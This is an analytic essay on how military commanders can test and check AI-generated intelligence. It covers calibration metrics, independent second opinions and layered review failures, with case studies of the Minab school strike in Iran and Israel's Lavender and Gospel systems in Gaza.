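The countryside detector has a precision of 28 percent and a recall of 95 percent, so its F1 score is 0.43. If attacks destroy half of the military objects, the score falls to 0.28 even though the detector is unchanged. This supports Pfaff's case, because the F1 score reflects a change in the situation that the detector's error rates would not. But to calculate recall, the staff has to know how many objects the detector missed, which usually means searching the area without it.

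Other measures rest on judgment. To measure plausibility, the staff lists competing explanations and scores how well each one accounts for the evidence. Two teams could do this separately and compare their scores, which would at least show whether the measure is consistent. Intelligibility is a more doubtful measure because Pfaff ties it partly to whether the output helps people reach explanations that lead to action they themselves would judge effective. A staff could give the software a high score simply because it trusted the software too much. The earlier experiments on long explanations suggest this could easily happen.

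Pfaff concedes that his measures are partial, that one of them may be subjective, and that nobody can fully assess a decision's quality until after it is carried out. He therefore proposes scoring every measure again in each cycle and watching the trend. A falling score would be a useful warning, but a rising one is harder to interpret because it could mean that the system is improving or that the staff has grown comfortable with it.

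For now, fit is more useful as a set of questions for a staff to debate than as a number for a commander to base her trust on. Exercises could test it, because the umpires know the opposing side's plan. They could ask many headquarters to score their own fit and estimate the enemy's intentions before revealing the answer. If the headquarters with high scores did not make better estimates, the score would be measuring how comfortable their staffs felt.

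### Getting an independent opinion back

The simplest way to restore a second opinion is to have the analyst write down his own judgment before seeing the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested a version of this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which people chose ingredient substitutions for meals with AI advice. Designs that made people think first, for instance by asking for their decision before showing the AI's, reduced their reliance on wrong advice compared with adding explanations. Participants tended to like the most effective designs least, so an army that chose its software by user satisfaction could choose a less effective one.

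The analyst needs to see the unlabeled film first to form his own judgment, because a box around a truck draws his attention to it. For larger questions, such as what the enemy intends, a staff can write its own half-page assessment before asking a language model. If the two assessments differ, the staff knows which reports to reread. If they agree, the agreement is stronger evidence than if the staff had read the model's answer first, though both may still have relied on the same bad report. No staff could do this for thousands of items, so it has to reserve the practice for the few on which the commander's plan depends.

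A dissenting cell is a small group whose job is to argue against the prevailing assessment. Israeli military intelligence set one up after Egypt and Syria surprised it in October 1973. The unit still existed in October 2023 but did not prevent Hamas's surprise attack. A commander may discount objections from people whose job is to object. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues, a person who sincerely disagreed also stimulated better thinking in a group than one who had the role of devil's advocate.

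A cell that checks AI-generated intelligence therefore needs its own evidence as well as permission to disagree. Its members could work from raw film, patrol reports and prisoner interviews, and see the platform's assessment only after writing their own. They should challenge only a few important assessments, and the staff should record whether the cell or the platform turned out to be right. Over several months, the commander would learn whether the cell's objections deserve her time.

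The commander can also look for herself. In *Command in War* (1985), the historian Martin van Creveld observed that routine reports become more uniform and less informative as they pass up through each level. He argued that a commander also needs a "directed telescope", a way to look directly at any part of the enemy, the terrain or her own forces that she chooses. Napoleon sent a small group of trusted officers to answer particular questions. In van Creveld's scheme, the commander uses routine reports to work out what to ask and the telescope to find the answer.

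A commander could check AI-generated intelligence by choosing a handful of items each day and tracing each one from the symbol on her map back to the original footage. Some need to come from outside the top of the software's list, or she will check only what the algorithm already highlights. She might include an item that the software ranked low and an assessment on which everyone agreed. She could also send an officer to the place itself, or to the analyst who confirmed the label, with orders to report to her alone.

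This practice can turn into interference. American commanders in Vietnam sometimes circled above a fight in helicopters and directed small units on the ground, and Matei and Reed warn that AI-driven visibility could tempt senior leaders to micromanage every tactical decision. A commander can limit the damage by using the telescope to ask questions and giving her orders through the normal chain. She also cannot expect to find many errors this way. If 3 percent of items are wrong and she traces six a day, she has a 17 percent chance each day of finding a wrong one. But if the officer who vouched for an item cannot produce the film, she has reason to doubt the other items he vouched for that morning.

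## When each layer assumes another has checked

By the time a target reaches a commander, an analyst may have confirmed it, an imagery specialist may have measured it and a lawyer may have cleared it. Each may have answered a different question and relied on someone else for the rest, so they can all approve a target even though nobody has examined the evidence for what it is. The commander may still be reassured by the number of people who raised no objection.

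### How silence becomes clearance

Suppose a military agency keeps a database of enemy sites and lists one building as a barracks. Software copies the entry onto a map and gives it a priority. An analyst checks that the coordinates match the building. A lawyer considers whether an attack on a barracks would be lawful and how many civilians live nearby, and the commander decides whether destroying it would help her plan. All three have done their jobs, but none has checked whether the building is still a barracks.

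Each person can have a sensible reason for not checking. The agency's staff expect whoever plans a strike to look at the site again. The analyst thinks the agency would have corrected an old entry, or that the software would have flagged it. The lawyer takes the analyst's identification as given. The commander has heard no objection from any of them.

A lack of objections is informative only if someone would have objected to a mistake. Suppose 10 percent of the entries in the database are out of date. If the agency flags 80 percent of these and no others, an entry without a flag has about a 2 percent chance of being out of date. If the agency has stopped checking, the chance is still 10 percent, but the entry looks the same on the commander's screen.

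The number of approvals can mislead her in the same way. In the table, which uses invented numbers, each of five people would catch 60 percent of wrong items by checking the evidence independently.

| What the five people do | Wrong items that get through, out of 100 | Approvals the commander sees |
|---|---|---|
| All check the evidence independently | 1 | 5 |
| One checks, and four rely on that check | 40 | 5 |
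| All compare the item with the same wrong record | 100 | 5 |
| Nobody checks | 100 | 5 |

Five people who carefully check an item against a wrong record catch no more errors than five who do nothing, but they may be more confident because they remember checking.

People can also become less attentive when they know that someone else has looked. In a 2023 experiment, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 people to search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half worked after a robot that had already marked most of the defects. Those who worked with the robot found an average of 3.3 of the defects it had missed, while those who worked alone found 4.2 of the same defects. Both groups searched about as much of each board, so the people working with the robot seem to have looked at some defects without noticing them. Adding a second reviewer can even let more errors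 through. If one reviewer alone would catch 80 percent of errors, but two who know about each other would catch only 50 percent each, the share missed rises from 20 to 25 percent.

Armies had this problem before they used AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that officers had used a badly flawed method to locate the intended target, a military procurement office. None of the databases for validating targets contained the embassy's correct location, and nobody in the review process caught either mistake. A reviewer who searched those databases for a protected building at the site would have found none and could easily have taken that as clearance.

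### The strike on the school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The fullest account of how the school became a target is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which also ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that many small failures, rather than one catastrophic decision, led to the strike.

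Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children, and a United Nations fact-finding mission also gives more than 150, according to Hindustan Times. Iranian state media counted at least 168 children and 14 teachers, as Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported for CNN in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. A letter from US senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), cites reports of at least 175 dead, including about 120 children. Amnesty International (2026) could not independently corroborate the number.

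The school building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base and still lay within the same walled compound, according to an Associated Press assessment carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Its pupils included both children of Guard officers and local children. Satellite images show the school and base as one site in 2013, but with a fence between them and a separate school entrance in 2016, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg's analysis of commercial images suggests that workers had finished the dividing walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

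The American targeting database, MIDB, still listed the site as a Guard facility. MIDB dates from the 1980s, and people often have to update it by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said it had "long-standing deficiencies". The Pentagon is years behind schedule in replacing it, according to an earlier Bloomberg report republished in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). MIDB also holds the American no-strike lists, so one neglected entry can leave a building listed as a military site when it should be on a no-strike list.

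In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote a remark about them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to MIDB, and the remark never reached commanders. The *New York Times* had previously reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. Over the following years, according to Bloomberg's June report, American personnel reviewed the building several more times without updating the database. The analyst may have thought writing the remark was enough, and later reviewers may have thought any important change would already be in the entry. Nobody has said publicly what they thought, but either assumption would explain why the reviews changed nothing.

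Correcting old records is slow. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, American intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand outdated targets there, and the critical ones took more than a year. In the mid-2010s, some of the data on Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old. Officials planning a new war therefore had good reason to expect outdated entries, though they may not have known which ones were outdated.

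In the last days of February, planners had to finalize targets for an opening assault that hit more than 1,000 in 24 hours. Negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, leaving planners only days to assess and approve the list, according to The New Indian Express. The Revolutionary Guard's naval arm was a high priority. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven Smart System with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken hours in past conflicts, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes.

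Several kinds of specialist took part in the review that followed. The Free Press Journal reports that investigators found personnel remained highly confident that the site was a Guard facility. If the reviewers all took the classification from the same database, their reviews gave the commander less reason for confidence than the same number of independent checks would have.

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel also thought the Maven software would flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they thought so. An officer who believed this would have assumed that a target without a flag had passed a check, when the software may never have run one.

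Three sources gave CNN a different account, according to The New Arab. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If that platform was separate from Maven, planners had a warning in one system while some of their colleagues took the lack of one in the other as reassurance. If it was Maven, at least some of the strike's planners saw a warning and went ahead. An army can solve the first problem by connecting its systems, but to solve the second it has to make people act on warnings.

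Frequent alerts are easy to ignore. Suppose 400 of 1,000 targets carried an age warning and five of those 400 had changed use. At 20 minutes each, rechecking all 400 would take 133 hours, or about 17 eight-hour shifts, and 395 of the checks would only confirm the old entry. An officer with two days left could easily come to see the warning as a formality and approve the five changed targets without knowing which they were.

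Civilian-harm specialists did not review the site either. They map the civilian surroundings of a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of these teams at the Pentagon by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Officials attribute the missing review to these cuts and to a separate decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were not mandatory, so a target could move forward without one.

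### How much the public record can support

The Pentagon had not published its inquiry into the Iran school strike by mid-October 2026. Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, though officials had not made a final decision on timing. House and Senate defense bills include provisions meant to force its release. The Pentagon says the investigation is still under way, but officials told Bloomberg it has been nearly complete for months.

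The account above therefore comes mostly from unnamed officials who said they could share only part of what they knew. Some of them may have an interest in blaming old data, software or the staffing cuts. Satellite pictures that anyone can examine support several details. But only the officials' accounts support the claim that personnel expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, and nobody has said publicly how many people expected this or how it affected their decisions.

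The inquiry may also have gaps. By July, Central Command had completed two stages of its standard post-strike assessment, but leaders had held off on ordering the third, a review of the intelligence behind the strike, as Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

None of the reporting shows that software chose the school by itself. Bloomberg reports that the site emerged from the process as a recommended target, which leaves open whether a person or an algorithm recommended it. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably an ordinary human mistake. They spoke less than two weeks after the strike, but their view is compatible with the later one. A person could have left the wrong classification in the database years earlier, and reliance on software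 could still have removed a point at which someone would have questioned it.

It is also hard to say how much difference AI made. The Belgrade error happened without it, and a staff with paper lists could have attacked the school using the same database entry. The best argument for blaming the software is that it let planners prepare a very large target list faster, and that some of them apparently thought it was doing a check that it was not. To measure its effect, investigators would have to compare error rates for similar targets prepared with and without Maven, and no such comparison is public.

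### Which check would have stopped the error

Linking the analyst's tool to the targeting database would have put the 2019 remark where planners could find it. But someone would still have had to read it and change the entry, and several later reviewers of the same building changed nothing. The link might have had little effect if it only added the remark to a long record, but it would probably have worked if it stopped the target from moving forward until someone had answered the remark.

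A newer satellite picture would have helped only if someone had studied it to find out what the building was for. Targeting officials reportedly used imagery that nobody had updated in the seven years before the strike, which would date it to 2019. Commercial pictures already showed the painted walls and soccer pitch in 2018, so if the officials' picture did date from 2019, the signs of a school might have been visible in it. The officials may have had an older or less detailed image, or they may have used the picture only to confirm the building's position.

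A search of public sources would have taken less work. The school had a local business listing and a website with dozens of photos of its pupils, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. If such a search took five minutes, checking all 1,000 targets would have taken about 83 hours, or one eight-hour shift for ten people, which is modest for a war's opening day. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that haste in an emergency is different from rushing to hit pre-planned targets in an operation that a government has chosen to launch.

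A review by civilian-harm staff would have given someone else a reason to look at the site, but officials could not say whether it would have raised doubts. The reviewers might have noticed the school if they had begun with a map of the surrounding area, but they could have repeated the mistake if they had accepted the target as a military building and estimated only how many civilians were nearby.

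Bloomberg's June report describes another step, target vetting, in which officials test the intelligence behind a target and look at new imagery. Pentagon doctrine makes it optional, though a former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip it for the first day of a campaign. Central Command did vet targets before the war. That vetting either left out the school or missed the error, and in both cases anyone who saw the target list marked "vetted" would have been falsely reassured.

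A simple check is therefore the most likely to have worked. Before the strike, someone who had not relied on the database entry would have used a different source to find out what the building was being used for. A recent picture, a public map or a local contact could each have served. The search has to cover each building that a missile will hit, because a search of the whole compound would have found a real military base.

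This answer benefits from hindsight. Many civilian buildings in Iran have no website, so a search that found nothing would have been weak evidence that a building was military. An enemy could also list a headquarters as a school on a public map. A match should lead an analyst to investigate further but should not decide the matter by itself. Software could do the first search, and Bloomberg reported in June that the Pentagon had introduced an AI effort along these lines.

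### Who answers for the data

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company also said there was no evidence its software was at fault at Minab. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts said the government has primary responsibility for the quality of what goes into Maven. On that reading, the fault lies with the agencies that kept the database entry and the people who used it without questioning it.

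This is a reasonable way to assign blame for the old entry. A company that supplies a mapping platform cannot visit every building in a foreign country, and it may not be allowed to change an official intelligence record. The Defense Intelligence Agency is responsible for both MIDB and its planned replacement. When Bloomberg asked about the database's faults and the mislabeled school, the agency described its methods in general terms and did not answer directly.

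But the same two people said that personnel who use tools such as Maven often understand them differently from how the contract describes them. That could easily happen with a platform that reduces many sources to one clean symbol. Several former senior military officials work for Palantir, some of them inside Central Command's headquarters, where their job is to keep the software running. An officer who sees them every day could assume that they are also responsible for the data.

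A vendor therefore has some responsibility for making the limits of its product plain, even if it has none for the data. The most useful place to show them would be the target's symbol, which could carry the date someone last confirmed the building's use, and the words "age not checked" if the software had not tested how old that date was. The military would have to supply the date, so neither side could do this alone. Commanders are responsible too, because they can ask which tests the software performs before they let their staff depend on it.

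After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Their addition shows only that the company could build them once somebody wanted them. It is not necessarily an admission that Maven should have had them earlier, because it doesn't show what the Pentagon had previously ordered.

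The new functions could also recreate the problem they are meant to solve. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are based on outdated records, and human reviewers who look for such errors catch half of them, so ten get through. The table shows what might happen once the software also checks for these errors, if people and software miss them independently.

| Share of stale records the software catches | Errors that get through if reviewers keep looking | Errors that get through if they stop |
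|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 6 |
| 40% | 6 | 12 |

With the weaker software, reviewers who stop checking let through more errors than they did before they had it. A commander therefore needs to know how often the new functions miss a stale record, but no one has published that figure. "Some anomalies" could mean that the functions caught most of the errors or very few.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

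According to several Israeli intelligence officers, Israeli commanders knew that the targeting software used in Gaza was often wrong and chose to use it anyway. That would be a different kind of failure from the one at Minab, where, as far as is known, the people who approved the target believed the record was right.

The Israeli military has used two main systems. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, told an interviewer that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new machine produced 100 in a day. In November 2023 the military said that the Gospel makes recommendations to human researchers, and that the aim is for its recommendation to completely match the identification made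 by a person.

That aim is ambiguous because a complete match could mean either that the software had become as good as a careful researcher working alone or that researchers had stopped disagreeing with it. To tell which, the military would have to record the researcher's identification before showing the software's recommendation, and it has not published such results.

The best-known claims about Lavender come from an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, two outlets run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the outlets that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to make sure the person was a man.

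This check tested very little. The officers reasoned that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so any woman marked as a target must be a mistake. Suppose the software marks 1,000 people as targets, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. A reviewer who confirms that each target is male will remove those 20 and leave 80 errors among 980 people. He can do this perfectly and still miss a civilian who has the same name as a fighter or is using a fighter's old phone.

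The officers also said that, about two weeks into the war, intelligence personnel manually checked a random sample of several hundred people marked by Lavender and judged the system right in about 90 percent of cases. The military then approved its widespread use. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 would have been marked by mistake. That total is only a rough guide because, according to the officers, the number of people marked changed with the score required. A lower threshold would probably have raised the share of mistakes as well.

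The Israeli military disputes this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The denial leaves much of the dispute unresolved, because a database that combines several sources into a rating could fit both descriptions. The directives also don't show how long analysts spent on each target or what they looked at.

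In December 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that the quality of this intelligence had also divided the Israeli military. Senior figures argued about whether machine-derived recommendations received enough scrutiny and whether the emphasis on technology had weakened the intelligence service's other skills. Former senior officers said an internal audit had found that some Arabic-processing software misunderstood important slang. The military replied that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians, and that an officer had to approve every recommendation. The article shows that insiders had doubts similar to those of outside critics, but it does not establish how many targets were wrong.

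Kahn and her co-authors cite that later reporting to argue that the confidence level commanders accepted mattered more than operators' haste. They doubt the +972 investigation's account of reviews lasting seconds, but the investigation partly supports their argument. Its sources say that commanders approved the system after learning that about one in ten of its identifications was wrong.

A commander's choice of threshold can affect the number of mistakes more than the work of all the reviewers together. In an invented example, software at a strict setting marks 1,000 people, 5 percent of them wrongly, which makes 50 mistakes. At a looser setting it marks 10,000, 15 percent of them wrongly, which makes 1,500. Even if reviewers caught half of the mistakes at the looser setting and none at the strict one, 750 would get through instead of 50.

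Both explanations can be true, because a commander who accepts a high error rate may also see little reason to give reviewers more time. An operator who knows his superiors have accepted the software's accuracy may then treat their decision as clearance for each person on the list. But finding that 90 percent of identifications in a sample were right does not show which of the thousands of people outside the sample were misidentified.

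Later reporting has strengthened the case that command decisions mattered. In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an order issued on the first day of the war allowed mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians each. The military acknowledged changing its rules after Hamas's attack but said it continued to follow the law. Strikes approved under such an order could kill civilians even when Lavender had identified the target correctly, so the number of civilians killed cannot show how often Lavender was wrong.

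A leaked database is not enough to estimate Lavender's error rate either. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported that Israeli military intelligence had listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead in May of that year. That was about 17 percent of the roughly 53,000 deaths Gaza's health authorities had counted by then. The military said the figures were incorrect. Even if they were accurate, the other deaths would include bystanders near correctly identified fighters, people identified by mistake, and fighters the database did not name. Estimating the error rate would require the list of people Lavender marked and independent evidence about each of them, neither of which is public.

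## Stated uncertainty, source records and second opinions from machines

To weigh one item without redoing the analysis, a commander needs to know how likely it is to be right, what evidence it rests on, and whether a person or machine able to disagree has examined it. An error rate for the whole system is not enough. Software can attach a probability, a source record and a review to every item, including the wrong ones, so a staff has to test these too.

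### Testing a stated probability

If a detector marks 100 items "90% likely" to be launchers and 72 prove to be launchers, it is overconfident by 18 points. A calibrated detector would have marked them 72%, because its stated probabilities match the share of items that prove to be launchers. The staff can detect overconfidence only by collecting many items with the same mark and finding out what each one was.

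Expected calibration error combines such gaps into one figure. The staff groups items by stated probability, finds the gap in each group between that probability and the share of items that proved true, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of items in its group. If a group has *n* of the *N* items, a stated probability *p* and a true share *t*, the error is the sum over all groups of (*n*/*N*) × |*p* − *t*|. The 100 items in this invented example belong to a set of 1,000.

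| Stated probability | Items | Proved true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 72 (72%) | 18 points |
| 70% | 300 | 195 (65%) | 5 points |
| 50% | 600 | 312 (52%) | 2 points |

The expected calibration error is 4.5 points, which a supplier could truthfully advertise. But the commander is most likely to act on the items marked 90 percent, where the gap between stated confidence and accuracy is four times as large, so she should ask for the gap in the group she intends to use.

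Confidence scores can also have a low calibration error and still be useless. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a system that has zero calibration error because it states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The countryside detector, which was right in 28 percent of its flags, could mark every flag "28% likely" and be perfectly calibrated, but the scores wouldn't help an analyst decide which flag to open first.

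The Brier score penalizes both faults. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true item as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower is better. For the 100 items above, a detector that gives every item 90 percent scores 0.23, and one that gives every item 72 percent scores 0.20. A detector that gave the 72 launchers 95 percent and the other 28 items 5 percent would score 0.0025.

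### Why calibration fails in new conditions

A change in the base rate can make a stated probability wrong, just as it changed the share of the countryside detector's flags that were right. Suppose the launcher detector's maker tested it on pictures in which half of the vehicles were launchers, and flags marked 90 percent were right 90 percent of the time. Such a flag is nine times as likely to appear on a launcher as on another vehicle. If the commander uses the detector where only one vehicle in ten is a launcher, other vehicles outnumber launchers nine to one, so flags marked 90 percent will be right only half the time. Where one vehicle in 50 is a launcher, they will be right about 16 percent of the time. The staff could correct the figure if it knew the new base rate.

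Errors are harder to correct when the enemy changes how its vehicles look. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) describes software that has learned to tell enemy vehicles apart partly by their camouflage. If the software highlights the camouflage as the reason for a label, an analyst who knows that the enemy paints several vehicles the same way can see that the label may be wrong. If the enemy then introduces a new pattern, the explanation may be meaningless, because the software has never processed a pattern like it.

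Tomsett and colleagues want software to report two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself, as when a picture lacks the detail needed to identify a familiar vehicle. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as with the new camouflage. In the first case, the commander could send a drone closer to get a better picture. In the second, she would need an analyst, because a sharper picture of an unfamiliar pattern would not help the detector much. Tomsett and colleagues use the example to argue for what software should do, and they call it somewhat contrived. They also say that epistemic uncertainty is still technically difficult to measure reliably.

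Engineers can adjust a model's probabilities after training. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists several methods, including histogram binning, which in the launcher example would replace each "90%" with the observed 72 percent. This works only while new items resemble the old ones. After the first snowfall, the staff may have only 20 results, 15 of them correct. That is consistent with a long-run share of correct results from about 51 to 91 percent, so the staff could not yet say whether the detector's 90 percent still held.

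### How well language models rate their own answers

A language model can write a percentage beside its answer, but it generates that number as text, just as it does its explanations. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, early 2025) tested the leading models of the time on very hard academic questions. They answered fewer than 15 percent correctly. Their calibration errors, which measure the gap between stated confidence and accuracy and give extra weight to large gaps, were above 70 points. The researchers had rejected questions that existing models could answer, so the result shows how models behaved at the limit of their ability, not in routine work.

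Newer models are far more accurate, but their stated confidence remains uneven. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) reported Brier scores for 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a baseline for calibrated random guessing despite reasonable accuracy. This can happen when a model is overconfident. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 60 percent of the time but always states 100 percent confidence scores 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 scored by a coin-tosser who always states 50 percent. An army that picks a model for its accuracy could therefore get less reliable confidence figures than a less accurate model would give.

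Poorly calibrated scores can still put answers in a useful order. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in one branch of mathematics that it thought it had at least a 50 percent chance of resolving. They dropped 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. When a problem it resolved was paired with one it did not, the resolved problem had the higher score in about 71 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. A military staff could use scores of that quality to decide what to read first without trusting the percentages themselves.

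None of these tests used intelligence material. For many questions about enemy intent or a target's importance, a staff would have no known answer to score a model's percentages against.

### What British decision-makers wanted to know

Even a well-calibrated probability is useful only if leaders know what to do with it. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how analysts should present "AI-enriched intelligence", meaning insights that come partly or wholly from machine learning, to ministers and senior officials. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, did the study for the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence from all sources, and GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency.

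Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers reviewed earlier research and held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials dealt with a fictional threat to an election, using made-up results from a technically plausible classifier.

The 16 officials questioned the AI-enriched intelligence much more closely than they normally would other sources. All were uncomfortable with results from a model that nobody could interpret, and they wanted open or secret intelligence to corroborate them. A minority asked about the model's training, evaluation and past use. The officials generally trusted AI more to identify that something had happened than to work out why. They would start an investigation based on its output, but would not take high-stakes action on that output alone.

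The participants' technical knowledge varied widely. Those who knew the most led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it, and one participant felt they knew too little about AI to make a decision. In a headquarters, the officer who understands the software best could likewise end up deciding how far everyone relies on it.

Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations:

- Write standard terms for AI-related uncertainty, and set a threshold for telling decision-makers that AI was involved.
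- Keep the final assessment readable for anyone, with technical detail available on request.
- Find out what training analysts need.
- Brief decision-makers and their staffs on the basics of AI and how organizations test it.
- Offer short expert briefings just before high-stakes decisions that depend on AI-enriched intelligence.
- Accredit AI systems against minimum standards, and have each organization test a system for its own problem.

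Accreditation would need regular renewal, because machine-learning models degraded over time in 91 percent of cases in research that Hughes and colleagues cite. They also propose that analysts reduce a model's technical measures to two, accuracy and historical consistency, and then combine these into a single rating of "statistical confidence". One rating is easy to read, but it would not show whether the doubt came from a blurred picture or from unfamiliar camouflage. A commander could still ask for the detail, but may not do so with only four minutes available.

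The study covers only strategic decisions, not operational or tactical ones, so it is indirect evidence about commanders. The officials also knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. In a fast campaign there would be no time for an expert briefing on each item, but a staff could brief the commander once on each kind of output before the fighting starts.

It is unclear how analysts interpret the uncertainty stated in AI output, according to *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report from an American national laboratory. Dreslin and Baweja proposed interviews to find out but had not yet held them. Earlier research they review suggests that people benefit most when they learn why a system is uncertain, rather than only that it is.

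### Words, numbers and pictures

American analysts express probability in set phrases. ODNI's *ICD 203, Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines seven bands. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95. If a commander orders 100 strikes on items rated "very likely", and every rating is calibrated, she should still expect between 5 and 20 mistakes. If she had seen the original numbers instead of the phrase, she would have known where in that range to expect the total.

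The directive also separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, and confidence is how good the basis for that judgment is. An analyst may judge an attack "likely" with low confidence if he has one old report, or with high confidence if he has many good ones. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Software can blur the distinction between the two, because what engineers call a "confidence score" is usually a likelihood. An officer who reads "confidence 90%" off a screen could lead his commander to think the evidence is strong. American intelligence has had trouble with this word before. According to the National Intelligence University, the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons used confidence language without explaining it.

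Readers do not interpret the set phrases as intended. *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Participants saw charts linking people to an insurgent group and estimated the chance that each person belonged to it. One chart showed the strength of each link in words, another by the darkness of the line, and a third by its thickness. The study measured participants' sensitivity on a scale where 1 means their estimates rose exactly in step with the intended probability and 0 means they were unrelated to it.

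| How the chart showed probability | Sensitivity | Same estimate when the link appeared again | Participants who read the scale in the usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.80 | 84% | 98% |
| Darkness of the line | 0.77 | 63% | 81% |
| Thickness of the line | 0.72 | 54% | 93% |

Words did better than line thickness, but their advantage over line darkness in sensitivity and repeated estimates was not statistically significant. Nearly one person in five took a darker line to mean a lower probability, so a map that uses shading needs a legend. Participants also seriously misunderstood some of the words. British analysts use "remote chance" for 5 percent or less, but participants' estimates ranged from 5 to 65 percent, with a median of 30. A commander who read that there was a "remote chance" of a school in a building could think the probability was tiny or more than 50 percent. English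 was a foreign language for the participants, which may explain part of the confusion, but it is also a foreign language for many NATO officers.

Dhami and colleagues did not test numbers, but the research they review supports using them because they are less open to interpretation. It also suggests that official definitions barely change how people privately interpret a phrase. Printing the percentage beside the phrase would at least save readers from having to remember a table. This would clarify what the staff mean without making an overconfident detector any more accurate.

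Commanders may not want likelihoods stated as numbers. In *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, Isaksen and McNaught interviewed ten senior Norwegian consumers of military intelligence, mostly of general or admiral rank, and eight analysts. Most of the officers preferred words. They found confidence ratings opaque, and several thought analysts supplied too many facts and were reluctant to predict. If time allowed, most wanted several possible explanations, each with its likelihood, and not just the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. The sample is small and the interviews predate today's language models, but few studies have included officers this senior.

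All the interviewees agreed that it is important to know whether collecting more intelligence could change the decision. Suppose an object is 80 percent likely to be a launcher, and the commander will fire only above 95 percent. A second drone pass that gives the right answer 90 percent of the time would raise the probability to 97 percent if it confirmed the launcher, and lower it to 31 percent if it did not. Either result would settle whether to fire, so the pass is worth waiting for. If the drone could only film the same netting from the same angle, the probability would stay near 80 percent and she would lose nothing by deciding now. Staff could add one line saying whether another look would help.

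### What a source record reveals

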